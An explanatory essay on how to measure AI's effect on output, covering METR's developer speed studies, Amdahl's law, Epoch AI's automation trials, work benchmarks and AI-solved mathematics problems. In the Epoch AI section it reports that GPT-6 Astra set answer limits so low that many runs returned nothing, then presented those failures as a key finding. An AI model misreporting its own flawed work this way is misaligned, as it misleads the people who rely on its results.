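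METR has tried to measure directly how much AI adds to programmers' output. Its first study ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers had worked on the projects for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

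METR began a larger study in August 2025. Ten developers returned from the first one, and this time AI made them about 18 percent faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to posts that presented this as METR's new finding, because METR considered the data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too small (METR, 2026). Suppose AI halves the working time of half of all programmers and does nothing for the rest. The average saving is 25 percent, but if everyone who benefits refuses to take part, the study will find no saving.

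Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

If we take the figures at face value, going from 20 percent slower to 20 percent faster multiplies the speed of work by about 1.4. Over roughly the same period, by Lewis's figures, time horizons grew from about one hour to five. Both ratios concern programming, but the second is more than three times the first.

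Lewis offers several possible explanations. Developers may have used the early gains to make their work more pleasant instead of faster. AI coding may feel productive while hindering good software development. Or the models may have been good enough for some time, while the products built on them and people's working habits took longer to catch up. In the last case, output could jump even if the models didn't improve.

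### Bottlenecks

Even a real tenfold speedup in programming would not make software projects ten times as fast. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software. The rest includes agreeing on requirements, reviewing and testing. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

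Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Speedup in writing code | Overall, if code is 25% of the work | Overall, if code is 35% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 10 times | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| Unlimited | 1.33 | 1.54 |

A tool that wrote code instantly would therefore speed up the whole project by about half at most. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90 percent of the work. That may well happen, since AI can also review and test code, and teams can reorganise their work around it. But a modest gain in output today doesn't show that the tool is only modestly better at writing code.

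### Work that is nearly good enough

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. Graders scored each result by the share of requirements it met, using the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

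The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this score is still a failure, and doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work. The requirements AI meets may be the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

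In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2's score was 1.3 times as high, and it missed about half as many requirements (18 percent against 35). But no model met the employee standard on any task, so Epoch AI could not hand over any tasks to either model, and the ratio between them on that measure is undefined.

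A model's unfinished work can still save time. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours from scratch. If she starts from the model's draft, she needs two hours to check it, plus time to fix it, in proportion to the number of requirements it misses.

| Score of the draft | Employee's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 hours | None |
| 65% | 5.5 hours | 1.8 times |
| 82% | 3.8 hours | 2.6 times |
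| 100%, still checked | 2 hours | 5 times |
| 100%, trusted | 0 hours | Unlimited |

The numbers are invented, but they show why output may barely change as models improve and then change a lot. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Which work to count

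The ranking on a benchmark of paid work can depend on which jobs it samples. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, selects fields by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues consider this a mistake, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November 2026, despite being weak at software engineering. It was well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's work.

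GDPval's weighting is better for estimating how much of today's economy AI could take over, and GDPx's is better for deciding whether the most expensive models are worth buying.

A related benchmark, ORGWorld, puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which they must handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the workdays, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 percent, and 13 of the 18 models tested completed less than 20 percent. An employer who could use only completed days would get more than three times as much from the best model as from any of those 13. As with METR's longer tasks, a fairly small difference in reliability could produce much of this gap.

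Ratios are also unreliable when nearly every attempt fails. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects. In its 2025 results, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. The best agent therefore completed about 1.5 times as many projects as GPT-5, but that ratio comes from six projects against four.

### Counting solved problems in mathematics

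The most impressive output ratio comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and people, many of them with heavy AI help, resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed problems. That is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the previous record of four in a year, or more than one order of magnitude.

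The factor still depends on the baseline. Fewer than 32 of these problems were resolved between 1992 and 2025, or less than one a year. The rate rose more than 60-fold if the baseline is an average year rather than the best one. The new rate also can't last, because at most 68 problems remain on the list and they would run out in about 13 months at that pace.

Both factors compare the output of mathematics as a whole with and without powerful AI, not the output of an AI system with that of a mathematician. People chose many of the problems and guided some of the work, and AI companies decided how much computing to pay for. The factors also don't show how much AI improved. If many famous problems were only slightly too hard for people, a small improvement in AI could have been enough to solve dozens of them at once.

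Solved problems are not equal units either. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the zeta function, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2 and therefore implies the October result. These could count as two advances or one. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance as judged by language models, sometimes lists a problem and a part of it separately. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes tiers of significance for Epoch's own set of open problems, based on mathematicians' opinions.

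A count of successes also leaves out the failures. The October result came from an OpenAI release covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372, or about 234, were fully solved, and very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model made about 17 attempts for each full solution, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. This is still cheap for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, although the proof about the zeta function probably took far more computing than most.

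The number of problems solved also doesn't measure practical value. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, which reduces a factor of log *n* in the running time to (log *n*)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, if nothing else changed, this would save less than a billionth of the time. Aaronson thinks that anyone who harps on the lack of applications misunderstands mathematical progress. He expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all these papers, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. That is a good reason to value the results, but it isn't an estimate of how much money they are worth.

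The factor of 16 also doesn't transfer to other fields, because mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it line by line if someone writes it in a suitable language. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof that a computer could check in this way. Developers can therefore make thousands of attempts and discard the failures at little cost. A law firm can't argue 4,000 cases and keep only the ones it wins, and a drug company has to wait for patients to respond before it knows whether a treatment works. Even research that consists mostly of reading, analysing data and writing may be hard to check. In Epoch AI's November round, every model failed every task. Three days after Epoch published it, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an unreleased version of Claude.
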